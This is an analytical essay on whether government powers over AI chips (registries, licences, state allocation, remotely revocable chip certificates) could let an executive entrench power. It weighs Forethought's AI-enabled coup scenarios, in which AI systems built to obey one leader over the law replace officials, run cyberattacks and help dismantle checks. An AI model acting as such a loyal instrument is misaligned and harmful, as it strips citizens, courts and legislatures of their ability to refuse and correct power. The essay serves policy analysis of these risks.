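# Government control of AI compute and the risk of executive entrenchment

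## What control of AI compute means and how leaders entrench themselves

Compute is the processing power used to train and run artificial intelligence. The most capable systems are trained and run on specialised chips in large data centres, and governments have started to treat those chips as goods to count, license, ration or withhold. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China since 2022. Britain, the European Union and the United States fund public computing centres for their own researchers. Bills before the US Congress would also require location checks on exported chips and federal permission for advanced AI work.

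The executive is the head of government or state, together with the agencies that person directs. Executive entrenchment happens when an incumbent weakens the institutions that could constrain or remove them, often by lawful steps. A leader who decides who may have AI chips might use that power against the legislators, judges, journalists and rival candidates whose job is to keep the leader in check. How serious this risk is depends a good deal on which power over chips the leader holds, because "control of compute" can mean anything from keeping a list of the machines to owning all of them.

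### Chips, clusters and what makes them governable

An AI chip does very large numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Most AI chips descend from the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which was originally built to draw images on screens and which AI researchers began using widely around 2010 to 2012. Training is the costly stage in which a model learns from data. One chip cannot train a frontier model, meaning a model at or near the highest general capability of its time, so developers link thousands of chips with fast networking into a cluster that works on one task. Running the trained model for users also takes chips, usually more in total than training did.

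*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes a detailed case for governing AI through this hardware. It compares chips with the other inputs to AI development, which are data, algorithms and skilled people. Anyone can copy published data and algorithms at almost no cost, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Talent is hard to measure and protected by civil liberties. A chip, by contrast, cannot do one person's work while it is doing another's.

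Sastry and colleagues name four properties that follow from this. Compute is *detectable* because a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and sits in an industrial building that needs permits and a grid connection. It is *excludable* because whoever holds a chip can keep everyone else from using it, if necessary by unplugging the network cable. It is *quantifiable* because an inspector can count chips and multiply by their rated speed. Its *supply chain is concentrated*. In 2020 one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips ordered by outside customers. TSMC depended on lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, and by the time of the survey Nvidia had more than 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPUs. Sastry and colleagues also estimate that fewer than one in 400,000 chips made in 2022 was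 a high-end AI chip for data centres, so a government could control frontier compute without restricting personal computers.

Each of these properties has limits. A satellite photograph shows a data centre but not what runs inside it. Developers need fewer operations every year to reach a given level of capability, so controls on compute become less effective at restricting older capabilities, even where they still restrict the most advanced ones. Chips are also smuggled. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, helped by a trade in which a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. That estimate gives little reason to think a domestic opposition could evade controls, because the smugglers' customers are outside the enforcing government's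 territory. A newspaper or a party that wanted an unauthorised cluster at home would have to hide a building and its electricity use from that government's police.

### Registry, licence and state allocation

Sastry and colleagues sort the uses of compute in governance into three capacities. *Visibility* is the ability to see who develops and runs advanced AI. *Allocation* is the ability to change who has chips, and so influence who builds which systems and when. *Enforcement* is the ability to prevent or punish breaches of the rules.

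Each capacity has a roughly matching instrument. A chip registry, which the government keeps or can consult, supports visibility by recording where advanced AI chips are and who holds them. A compute licence is the official permission required to buy, build or operate chips or clusters above a set size. It supports enforcement because an official can refuse or revoke it. State allocation means the government itself decides who receives chips or computing time, through ownership, priority orders or rationing. The instruments overlap, since refusing a licence also changes who has compute.

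Suppose a university and a newspaper group in the same country each want a cluster of 2,000 H100s. The university plans to train a model on hospital scans, and the newspaper group plans to run models over leaked ministry documents. Each cluster would draw about 2.5 megawatts, which would make it hard to hide.

Under a registry alone, both get their chips. The sellers report the transfers, and an official can look up that the newspaper now holds 2,000 chips of a given type at a given address. The entry does not show what the chips compute, and the official cannot refuse any transfer. The only offence is failing to report, and the only discretion left is over whom to audit. Even so, a hostile government would know when a newspaper it dislikes acquired substantial computing power, and where to send tax inspectors. Sastry and colleagues themselves ask how "corrupt or oppressive policymakers"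 might misuse such data, and they want an answer before anyone sets up a registry.

The Chip Security Act, which US lawmakers are negotiating as part of the annual defence bill, would create something close to a registry for chips sent abroad. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a committee text from March 2026 that covers chips which companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The Commerce Department would choose among several ways to check their location, including site inspections and "pings". A ping estimates a chip's distance from a trusted server by timing a signal sent there and back. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could do it, according to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking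 Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026). If he is right, the same method would work just as easily on chips inside the United States, and only the scope of the statute would limit it to chips abroad.

Under a licensing system, both buyers must apply, and the application can give the official far more information than a registry entry would, including the cluster's purpose, owners, financing and security arrangements. The official can refuse, attach conditions or delay. The room for favouritism depends on the wording of the law. If the statute grants a licence within sixty days to any applicant who meets published security standards, a refusal of only the newspaper's application is easy to spot and challenge. If the test is "the public interest", the official might approve the university in March and still be asking the newspaper for further documents in December,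 and a judge would struggle to say when the delay became a refusal.

The size threshold leaves room for discretion too. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ at its peak, so the threshold was about 100,000 chips, fifty times the size of either cluster in the example. If licences were required only above that level, neither the university nor the newspaper would need one, but an official with the power to lower the threshold could require both to apply.

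It is reasonable to let officials adjust the threshold, since a fixed one becomes outdated as chips and algorithms improve. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, shows how broad that discretion can become. The bill would license AI development rather than chips themselves. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the secretary of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would have total authority to define "advanced" AI, and that AI labs would have to open their data centres to the department. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's own summary, describes an expert board with an advisory role. In September, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti,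 2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Wilkins, writing after Democrats won the incoming majority in November, thought it was gaining momentum.

State allocation can be mild or severe. In the mild form, the government buys a cluster and lends out time on it, and a newspaper it turns down can still buy chips elsewhere. In the severe form, the government is the only seller. Sastry and colleagues describe a "compute reserve" that would buy most or all of the leading manufacturers' cutting-edge chips at market price, then resell them or lease time on them to set the pace of AI progress. An official at such a reserve would see every order and might see some of the work run on the reserve's own machines. Because chips are scarce, the official could put the newspaper at the bottom of the list and explain that hospital scans came first, without ever refusing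 it outright. A biased decision would look much the same from outside as an ordinary one, which makes this the hardest of the instruments to police. Sastry and colleagues list excessive power for the people who run the reserve among its drawbacks.

Remote enforcement, meaning technical control of a chip from a distance, could strengthen any of these instruments. Sastry and colleagues describe a version in which each chip holds a digital certificate that the regulator periodically renews. If the certificate lapses, the chip slows down or stops. To take away a newspaper's existing cluster today, a government would normally need a court order or a raid, either of which would attract public attention. With expiring certificates, it could disable the cluster by declining to renew them. Sastry and colleagues call such mechanisms speculative and unproven, and they propose five guardrails for compute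 governance in general, including an exemption for small-scale hardware.

### How leaders escape their checks

The same survey warns that governments could use compute governance to "prop up the powerful, and entrench authoritarian regimes". Judging that warning requires some knowledge of how leaders usually entrench themselves.

In a constitutional democracy, several bodies can stop the executive. The legislature writes the laws and approves spending, and courts strike down unlawful acts. Voters can remove the incumbent at the next election, and a free press tells them what they need to know to make that choice. These checks and balances work only while each body can act against the leader's wishes without losing its independence, budget or licence.

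The fastest way around them is a coup. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 interview on the AXRP podcast, Forethought researcher Tom Davidson distinguishes military coups from executive ones. In a military coup, officers overthrow the government abruptly and illegally. Davidson takes his account of how this works from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers do not want to fight one another, so each tries to end up on the winning side. The plotters must therefore convince the army that they have already won, which is why they try to seize the radio station. A tenth of the army can be enough if the rest cannot find out how many of their colleagues are still loyal to the old government.

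An executive coup starts with someone who already holds office, but definitions of the term differ. The political scientist Nancy Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, reserves it for an elected leader who suspends the constitution outright and takes power all at once, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992. She counts five such coups in the 1990s and only one in a democracy, in Niger, between 2000 and 2013. Davidson uses the term for a slower process, in which the head of state fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists and rewrites the law until no checks remain, though nobody can say exactly when the last one disappeared. Bermeo calls this slower process *executive aggrandizement*. It is the most common route to entrenchment, and it can succeed without a coup in her strict sense.

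In executive aggrandizement, elected leaders weaken the checks on their power one by one through legal channels: referendums, new constitutional assemblies, or existing courts and legislatures in which their supporters have gained a majority. For Bermeo, the defining feature is that each change is made by a vote or by a freely elected official's decree, so the leader can present it as the will of the people. Turkey under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan is one of her two main examples. A 2010 referendum gave the president the power to name fourteen of the seventeen judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law gave the justice minister control over the body that disciplines judges, and within six months more than 3,000 sitting judges had lost their posts.

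Turkish newspapers and broadcasters lost their freedom partly through new criminal and defamation laws and partly through less visible pressure on their owners. Many belonged to holding companies that depended on government contracts, so a reporter who angered the government put the owner's other businesses at risk. During the Gezi Park protests of 2013 alone, employers fired more than eighty journalists. A newspaper that depended on an official for its computing power would be vulnerable in much the same way, and its editors would know this before anyone threatened them.

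Rafael Correa took similar steps in Ecuador, with larger majorities. In a 2007 referendum, 82 per cent of voters backed his call for a constitutional assembly. The assembly then sent Congress into permanent recess and took over its lawmaking. Later rules made journalists legally liable for information that the state did not consider verified and in context, and allowed the state to dissolve citizens' groups that it judged a danger to security or the public peace.

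Opponents find such changes hard to fight. Healthy democracies change their election and media laws all the time, as Bermeo points out, so a hostile purpose is difficult to prove, and arcane changes rarely bring out a crowd. *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* (Haggard and Kaufman, 2021) reaches a similar view from sixteen cases. It finds that polarisation and control of the legislature help the leader, and that the small size of each step also helps because it divides and disorients the opposition. A revised licensing threshold for data centres would be a particularly arcane change.

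Bermeo also saw reason for hope, because slow erosion leaves some elections and some civil society standing, and opponents can use them to win power back. Part of her evidence was Venezuela, where the opposition had just won a supermajority in the legislature at the end of 2015. Ten years later, Davidson told AXRP that Venezuela was the best case study of the whole process, from a healthy democracy to a country that most observers regarded as authoritarian by 2020. Venezuela shows that the chance of reversal can run out, though one country does not refute Bermeo's argument. Davidson expects advanced AI to help the incumbent in such struggles, especially one with exclusive access to capabilities far stronger than anyone else's.

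### Three positions

People who accept most of this still disagree about what governments should do. Some think government powers over compute are dangerous in themselves, because a leader bent on entrenchment could use them to monopolise advanced AI. Others think narrow oversight of the very largest clusters is safe and necessary, because frontier AI could do irreversible harm. A third group would accept central public control of frontier AI if several independent parties shared that control.

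They part on a handful of questions:

- How much political advantage does a larger share of compute actually give? If the answer is "not much", the first position loses most of its force.
- When governments have controlled other scarce goods, how often have they turned that control on their critics?
- How much can the executive already do to chips and AI companies under existing law? A narrow new statute adds less danger if the broad powers are there anyway.
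- Would legal limits on a compute regulator survive a leader who has already captured the courts that apply them?
- Can engineers and lawmakers divide control over chips and models so that no single office can act alone, and would the division last once the leader wanted it gone?

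## The case that compute powers would help an executive monopolise AI

Writers who think compute powers are dangerous in themselves fear different things. Some worry about large companies, some about regulators of any kind, and only a few about a president or prime minister. Their claims still fit together into one argument, which leads from a licensing office to an entrenched leader in five premises:

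1. Compute powers give officials discretion over who can build and run advanced AI.
2. An incumbent can use that discretion to favour allies and starve rivals.
3. The result is exclusive access: the incumbent's circle can use AI far stronger than anyone else's.
4. Exclusive access weakens the people and institutions that restrain a leader.
5. The loss is hard to reverse.

Each premise relies on the one before it, so the conclusion is less certain than any single step. If each step had a 70 per cent chance of holding once the previous ones did (an invented figure), the whole chain would have about a 17 per cent chance of holding. A 17 per cent chance of permanently losing constitutional government would still be alarming. The early premises also matter on their own. An official who denies a newspaper chips because he dislikes it has wronged the newspaper, even if nobody goes on to monopolise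 AI.

### Who makes the argument, and what they fear

Some support for this argument comes from people who favour compute governance. Sastry and colleagues concede that more central authority over large amounts of compute means more central control of an "increasingly crucial economic and political resource", which "carries serious risks". They note that centralised power has helped rulers suppress dissent and entrench existing inequalities, and that companies may try to use the state's new powers for their own ends. They cite two critics, Jeremy Howard and Adam Thierer, on these risks.

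*Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper many of whose authors had links to OpenAI or Google, proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for developers of the most capable models. Howard (2023), a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, responded in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He argues that such a model is a general-purpose device, like a computer or a pen, so nobody can guarantee that its users will do no harm with it. A regulator who insists on safety must therefore keep the public away from the model itself and allow only a narrow service built on it, such as a chatbot. The people inside the company keep full access. They can retrain the model for new tasks, study and alter its internals, and use it to build a better one, so their lead over everyone else grows.

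Howard writes that a licensing system would give an "undemocratic licensing board" the final say over who may build the most powerful technology on the planet, which could make the board the most powerful group in the world. He worries mainly about entrenched companies, though, and discusses government mostly when he predicts that people who crave power will seek jobs either at firms with big models or in the departments that make the decisions. Howard doesn't extend this reasoning to executive entrenchment, but a president would have no need to seek such a job, because the department already answers to the president.

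He also says that his argument depends on how powerful AI becomes. If it turns out to be merely a significant technology, he expects licensing to do limited damage, mostly by sheltering a few incumbents. The danger he describes arises if AI becomes the most powerful technology in history. In 2023 he thought there was plenty of time to find out, and he cited a forecast that put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1 per cent. Progress since then has made that forecast look far too low, which removes his reason for waiting but strengthens his warning about unequal access.

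Howard would rather regulate what people do with AI than what they build. In a follow-up, *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), he instead distinguished between *deploying* a model in a product and *releasing* the model itself. He noted that big companies mostly deploy, so rules aimed at release would spare them and fall on the people who publish their models for others to use. Under either distinction, a licence to own chips is far from regulating use, because it applies before anyone has built anything.

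Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, raises a broader objection. He defends "permissionless innovation", a general freedom to develop new technology without first asking a regulator. *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (Thierer, 2023) deals mostly with proposals for worldwide control, including one for tracking computing hardware with built-in government access to data. He argues that such a system might fail to prevent a catastrophe while enabling "highly repressive state controls" on communication and movement. He allows exceptions, such as automated policing with facial recognition, where he thinks precautionary rules may be necessary, so even here his distrust is partly of what governments would do with AI.

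Dean Ball accepts much more oversight than Thierer does. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ball proposes that private bodies, authorised and supervised by government, certify AI developers who opt in. In return, developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. He agrees that the state can track chips much more easily than software, and he thinks US export controls have worked reasonably well. But he opposes a single central regulator, and especially on-chip governance, in which a small extra processor on each AI chip reports on the chip or checks what it is doing.

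Ball says that if such a processor examined every computation to block malicious ones, it would amount at the very least to "a government-mandated security vulnerability in all frontier AI computing hardware", and at worst to a backdoor that let the government watch all AI work on those chips. He points to the Chinese hackers who entered American telephone networks, at least partly through the wiretapping access that US law requires. Better security engineering would help keep foreign spies from exploiting a vulnerability, but it would not stop an incumbent from using a backdoor against domestic opponents. The objection is much weaker against a chip that reports only its location than against one that inspects its owner's work.

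The fullest statement of the narrower worry, that one person or a small group might end up in sole control, is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson and two colleagues. They describe how a head of state could use AI to escape all restraint, yet they want governments to oversee AI companies more closely and the companies to share information about how they use their compute.

Two hypothetical cases show how much these objections differ. In one, a law requires licences for large clusters, but no official can refuse a licence unless a court and the opposition party agree. In the other, there is no regulation and a single company has bought nearly all the advanced chips. Thierer's principles count against the licensing law, however widely it shares power, because developers would still need permission. Forethought's reasoning gives much less cause to object to that law and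 strong cause to fear the company. The five-premise argument depends only on the worry about a single controller, so someone who does not object to regulation in general can accept all of it.

### Discretion and favouritism

The first premise is the easiest to support. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Congress for an agency that would license AI work above a certain scale and "could take that license away". Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* reports that Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, echoed him shortly afterwards. Because the agency could revoke licences as well as grant them, it would have power over every company in the business for as long as the company operated, not just when it applied.

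Three years later, in July 2026, Smith complained to Fortune (2026) that the United States had "regulation without transparent or complete rules". The Commerce Department had just used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide, citing a cybersecurity risk. Officials then pressed OpenAI to hold back its GPT-5.6 models and limit early access to partners the government had vetted. According to Fortune, even the labs that built the models had to guess what the policy was. Smith's company has a lot of money at stake, but he does not oppose all regulation, since he had supported licensing.

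These decisions concerned models, and the department made them without any new compute law. They show that US officials already have wide discretion over who may use advanced AI. Nothing in them shows that anyone used that discretion for partisan ends, and the cybersecurity reason may have been sound. But without published rules, a company or a court has little basis for judging them.

Defenders of compute governance can fairly reply that not every compute power is dangerous, since a registry or a tightly drafted licence leaves officials little to decide. The reply is weaker over the long run, because a narrow power can grow. Ball's example is the US export controls, which officials introduced in October 2022 and presented as a "small yard, high fence", meaning tight restrictions on a few products for China. Buyers found ways around them, legally and illegally. Within about two years, he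 writes, making the policy work had come to mean regulating large data centres, advanced chips and the use of frontier models in every country.

So a law's original wording is only part of the evidence for the first premise. It would be more informative to know how often agencies have widened similar powers, and whether they had to go back to the legislature to do it.

The second premise, favouritism, requires a motive as well as a power. Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) suggests that a government stake in AI companies might supply one. Thierer opposes both "hard" nationalisation, in which the state owns AI companies outright, and "soft" versions such as equity stakes or profit-sharing deals. Senator Sanders had proposed that the government own half of each large AI company, and news reports described early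 talks between Trump administration officials and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic about shares or profits. Thierer warns that officials in a part-owned industry would have to determine "which firms deserve support". A government that owned part of one developer and rationed chips to its competitors would have a financial reason to treat those competitors unfairly, even if its officials had no political motive.

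Ball's account of regulators raises a somewhat different concern. He draws on public choice economics, which studies officials, lobbyists and politicians as people with interests of their own. AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, teachers, media companies and many others, and he expects all of them to lobby a central regulator. The regulator would become a "legal chokepoint" where they could slow AI down or make it less useful. He also thinks legislatures should settle such conflicts in the open, whereas an agency would tend to hide them in technical rules. This is a serious complaint, but it is about too many people having influence over the regulator. One leader would struggle to use an agency that hospitals and bar associations were pulling in different directions, unless the leader could overrule all of them.

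The second premise is still open to the objection that officials hold many powers they could abuse and mostly don't. The most direct evidence of whether they would abuse this one would come from comparing similar applicants, such as two media groups of the same size that asked for the same chips, where one had criticised the government and the other hadn't. No compute licensing system has existed for long enough to allow such comparisons, so the best substitute is the record of governments that controlled other scarce goods.

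### From favouritism to exclusive access

A leader could treat applicants for chips very unfairly and still be far from a monopoly on AI. Suppose a president's officials deny chips to an opposition newspaper and two small AI labs, then approve a huge order from a friendly company. The friendly company's established competitors still have their data centres and their own frontier models. The friendly company's staff, rather than the president, have full access to the best system it builds. For the president to gain exclusive access to the best AI, the company would have to pull far ahead of its competitors, and the president would have to gain control of its systems.

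Forethought gives reasons to think that both could happen. Rising training costs are driving smaller developers out. Once AI systems can do AI research themselves, the leading developer might improve much faster than the rest. Governments might also merge projects for security or to pool their chips. A developer in the lead could extend it by buying more chips or by lobbying for restrictions on competitors. A politically controlled licensing office would be most useful at this point, because it could make a temporary lead last by refusing to let other developers expand.

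Access within the leading project could narrow for reasons that sound sensible. A system that is excellent at designing weapons or breaking into computers would be dangerous to publish, so the developer would restrict it to fewer and fewer employees. Forethought expects that a head of state could still demand access on national security grounds, and that employees would find it hard to refuse. If AI systems take over the research, most of those employees will have no reason to use the strongest models, leaving only a handful of executives and officials who know what the systems can do. The restriction on GPT-5.6 was much milder, but it put officials in a position to influence who saw a frontier model first.

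The critics also say that compute controls would not work, which is the most awkward objection to their argument. Howard says that limits on training compute are "impossible to enforce". In his view, people around the world could link their gaming computers over the internet to train a model together, as volunteers did for the scientific projects Folding@home and SETI@home. Thierer calls global surveillance of AI "both highly unworkable and dangerous". If governments cannot control compute, no president can monopolise AI by controlling it, and the argument fails at its third premise.

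Howard partly answers this by arguing that restrictions would bind people who obey the law, while governments, rich companies and thieves would get the full models anyway. That would create a privileged class, but it would be quite a large one with many members who distrust one another, which falls short of exclusive access for a single leader.

Sastry and colleagues distinguish between absolute and relative capability. Old capabilities get cheaper and spread whatever governments do, but the compute needed for the best model of the day keeps rising. As long as larger training runs give better results, only a few organisations can afford them. In 2024 they judged it technically infeasible to train models by linking huge numbers of scattered gaming chips. A year later Ball reported that people were training "modestly sophisticated" models across distributed networks, though these were not frontier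 models. A government could therefore keep the newest AI for itself even if it couldn't stop last year's AI from spreading.

This makes the premise defensible but changes its meaning. The relevant measure is the gap between the strongest system that a leader's circle can use and the strongest one available to its opponents. It also matters how long the gap lasts and whether distributed training is shrinking it. A three-month lead in writing software would probably not bring down a republic, but a three-year lead in breaking into computers might.

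### Replacing the people who could refuse

The fourth premise is where AI differs most from other things governments have rationed. A president who controls the supply of paper or fuel still needs people to carry out orders. Forethought starts from the point that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and a working population, any of whom can refuse, leak, resign or deliberately do the job badly. Davidson and his colleagues regard ordinary people's reluctance to follow unlawful orders as one of the crucial checks on power throughout history.

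AI could remove that check if AI systems became good enough to do the work of officials and soldiers, and if someone built them to obey one person. The second condition is fairly plausible because a head of state has real authority and can ask for obedience without admitting to any plan. In one of Forethought's illustrations, a popular president puts AI systems throughout the executive branch and demands that they prioritise presidential directives, with minimal checks on whether an order is legal. The press objects and officials resign in protest, but the resignations leave more posts for the AI systems to fill, and the courts allow the programme to continue.

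In a second illustration, a government that fears a rival power hurriedly buys robots to replace soldiers. Their developers train them to follow both the law and the commander-in-chief, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. Forethought considers this a serious difficulty even when everyone means well, because different authorities disagree about what the law is in a constitutional crisis, and people may be reluctant to let a machine decide which of them is right. A leader is also most likely to issue an unlawful order during a crisis.

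Loyal systems would also help the leader with everyday government. Most states have too few staff to enforce all their laws. With cheap AI labour, a government could audit every opposition donor and prosecute every minor breach by a hostile newspaper, all within its existing legal powers. This fits the lawful, step-by-step entrenchment that Bermeo describes. A leader who purges the courts or the tax service today has to find human replacements, some of whom may act independently.

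Exclusive access would also give a leader better strategic advice and stronger cyber capabilities. A large, highly skilled AI workforce could advise the leader on how to win elections, form alliances, exploit loopholes and dismantle checks while keeping each step deniable. It could also explain how to get loyal AI systems into the army and test whether they were loyal enough. Forethought suggests that a leader could use cyber capabilities to break into military communications and make a coup look certain to succeed, without seizing a radio station. If robots had replaced many of the soldiers, the leader might disable some and take command of the rest.

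Forethought puts several of these pieces together in a short story about an executive coup:

1. A head of state cites national security and brings all frontier AI development under a new government agency.
2. He gains exclusive personal access to a huge AI workforce with superhuman skill in political strategy, persuasion and legal analysis.
3. His party uses precisely targeted messages to win landslide elections.
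4. He has his AI systems watch the population and bring selective lawsuits against opponents.
5. The systems carry out a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and he blames a foreign power and invokes emergency powers.
6. Once his hold over public opinion is strong enough and few checks remain, he dissolves the legislature and replaces it with a body of his own.

Forethought labels this scenario illustrative, and none of it has happened, so it is not evidence. It is useful for showing where the argument needs facts. It assumes that superhuman persuasion exists and can produce landslide election victories, that nobody credible exposes the false attribution of the cyberattack, and that judges accept the emergency. It also assumes the president can already take over the whole industry. A compute law would matter to the scenario mainly if it let him do that without a vote in the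 legislature.

The scenario also depends on AI that surpasses the best human experts in the relevant fields. In April 2025, Davidson and his colleagues said this was far beyond the systems of the time. The gap has since narrowed, at least in computer security, given that the Commerce Department had a cybersecurity reason to pull two models from the market in June 2026. But finding flaws in software doesn't show that an AI could win elections, where the other side also campaigns and voters already have opinions.

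The strongest objection to the fourth premise is that opponents may have strong AI of their own. Forethought accepts that if everyone had access to these capabilities, different groups could keep one another in check. The premise therefore depends on the size of the gap in access. Refusal could also persist in new forms. Engineers and procurement officers can decline to install a system that puts the president above the law, and developers can train AI to refuse unlawful orders, a rule Forethought recommends.

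Researchers can gather evidence on this premise before any coup by running controlled trials of AI persuasion and hacking. Legislators and auditors can also ask whose instructions a government's AI systems follow, what those systems do when an instruction is illegal, and which human officials they have replaced. An electoral commission that hands its work to systems under the president's control would be a much stronger warning sign than a large order for chips.

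### Whether a country could recover

The last premise combines two different claims. Howard first argues that people who profit from a bad regulation will defend it. He borrows a comparison with leaded petrol, which stayed in use long after safer ways of solving the same engine problem were available. He also claims that only violence can undo very large differences in wealth and power. This second claim goes too far, because Bermeo's evidence includes opponents who fought back through elections, sometimes after years of losing ground.

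Forethought writes about rulers and gives specific reasons why such recoveries might stop. Strikes lose their force when AI can do the strikers' jobs. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies depends less on its taxpayers' goodwill, as in some oil-rich countries. Coups and palace revolts usually depend on insiders, but a ruler with loyal AI could replace even his closest allies. He might also leave AI systems in place to pursue his goals far into the future. If all this happened, the surviving elections and civic groups that give Bermeo hope would no longer be enough for a recovery.

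The reply is that leads in technology fade and governments reverse their decisions, often quickly. The widening of US export controls that Ball describes ended in a January 2025 rule on the worldwide spread of advanced chips and models, which the Trump administration announced in May that it was withdrawing. This broad compute power did not last, but it fell after an election had changed the government, so it is weak evidence of what would happen once elections could no longer do that. Judging the fifth premise properly would take evidence on how long AI leads last when a government protects them, how often leaders give up emergency powers, and how many countries recover after an incumbent has captured the courts.

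Nobody could observe the final stage of this argument until it was too late to act, so Forethought puts most of its effort into the earlier stages. Davidson and his colleagues admit that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards they propose. They also suspect that many would-be autocrats are opportunists, who would take sole power if the chance arose but would not spend years working for it. A rule that a determined president could eventually remove may still stop an opportunistic one.

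## The case for compute oversight within narrow limits

Supporters of narrow oversight challenge the first step of the five-premise argument. They argue that if a law covers only the few organisations with enough chips to train a frontier model, and requires little more from them than information, officials have few decisions to abuse. Sastry and colleagues give the most developed version of this view, though they present it as a set of options and disagree among themselves about which, if any, would be desirable.

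The other argument for oversight is that, without some duty to report, a company can train a frontier model on its own chips and tell nobody how many it used or why. Sastry and colleagues list four ways a government could learn more. It could estimate a company's capabilities from public information about its chips, require developers and cloud providers to report the compute they use for training, keep an international chip registry, or use privacy-preserving methods to check what chips are computing.

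Even without a public record, Nvidia already knows a good deal about who uses advanced compute. It sells chips to neoclouds, which are cloud companies that rent out computing time. Before allocating them chips, Nvidia now requires a list of their customers and how much capacity each one needs, according to Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. Nvidia also rations the supply, and it can take chips back if a data centre falls behind schedule. A president who wanted this customer information would have only one firm to pressure, while legislators, journalists and voters cannot see it.

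A public registry might even help restrain an incumbent, if it covered the government's own clusters and the opposition could read it. If legislators learned from the registry that the president's agencies and one friendly company held half the country's AI chips, they would have an early warning of exclusive access that would be hard to get any other way. Real proposals may fall well short of this.

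### The five guardrails

Sastry and colleagues would first exclude small-scale AI compute, and all compute unrelated to AI, from any scheme. They estimated that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips in 2022. As a share of all chips, they put AI chips at one in 400,000. They also estimated the computing cost of a training run of 10²⁶ operations at about $100 million.

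A threshold of that size is far beyond the reach of ordinary users. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. A developer with 32,000 chips could finish it in three months. The newspaper group in the earlier example, with its 2,000 chips, would need four years.

Both estimates are out of date. The 2022 share predates most of the boom in AI data centres, so the share today is probably higher. The $100 million was a 2024 price, or about $1.44 per chip-hour in this example. Newer chips do more computation per dollar, so the same run costs less and more organisations can afford it.

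Faisal reports that since 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has required a US licence for any overseas data centre that supplies more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies headquartered in China. An H100 scores roughly 15,800 points on the scale used in US export rules, so the threshold is about 760 chips. At the same 40 per cent of peak speed, a cluster of that size would take ten years to complete 10²⁶ operations.

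Officials set the threshold low because they wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they could not buy, and a high threshold would have let those companies split their work among several data centres. But the example shows that who counts as a "large user" depends partly on what the government wants the rule to do. A government that wants to find frontier developers can set the threshold high enough to exclude the newspaper, but one that wants to deny compute to a particular group has good reason to set it in the hundreds of chips.

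Oversight that leaves out small users will also miss some dangerous systems. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that some narrow models with dangerous capabilities need little compute, and they give specialised military AI as an example of a risk that calls for other policies. Supporters of narrow oversight have to accept this gap. If they lower the threshold in response to each such system, they will bring in the small users whose exclusion made the scheme safe.

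Under the next guardrail, policymakers would research and implement practices and technologies that protect privacy. A registry could do this simply by not collecting data the regulator doesn't need. Checking what a chip computes is far more intrusive, since the newspaper's work on leaked documents might identify its sources. Methods for confirming a few facts about a workload without revealing the rest still need research. A government that took the guardrail seriously would therefore not require any monitoring of workloads until these methods were ready.

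Sastry and colleagues would also restrict compute controls to risks that justify action *ex ante*, meaning before any harm has happened. Most laws impose penalties afterwards, so a newspaper can print what it likes and then answer for any libel. Acting beforehand makes sense when the harm could be so large or permanent that a later penalty would be useless, as with the release of a dangerous pathogen, but not for defamation, fraud or embarrassing a minister. This guardrail does the most to protect political opponents, provided that the statute names the risks. If officials can decide what counts as a risk, a hostile government will claim that leaked documents endanger national security.

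The guardrails also include a periodic review of which computing technologies the controls cover. Better chips are a reason to raise a threshold, but better algorithms are an equally good reason to lower it. A legislature could let officials raise the threshold on their own authority but reserve for itself any decision to lower it. Officials could then grant exemptions easily, while extending the controls to a newspaper, for example, would require a public vote in the legislature.

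Finally, every control should come with substantive and procedural safeguards, such as limits on what the regulator may demand and a right of appeal. The other guardrails depend heavily on this one, because somebody has to overrule an official who ignores them.

Sastry and colleagues write that subtle design details could determine whether a policy does more good than harm. They address their advice to "policymakers", by which they mean "(ideally legitimate) authorities". That audience is reasonable for a policy survey, but it means the guardrails can help a well-meaning government avoid accidents, while a leader bent on entrenchment would ignore them. How well they would constrain such a leader depends on how many of them legislators have written into law, or engineers have built into chips, before that leader takes office.

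### What the Chip Security Act would do

The Chip Security Act is the closest thing to a current test of narrow compute oversight. Its versions differ a lot, and much of the disagreement about it comes from people discussing different versions.

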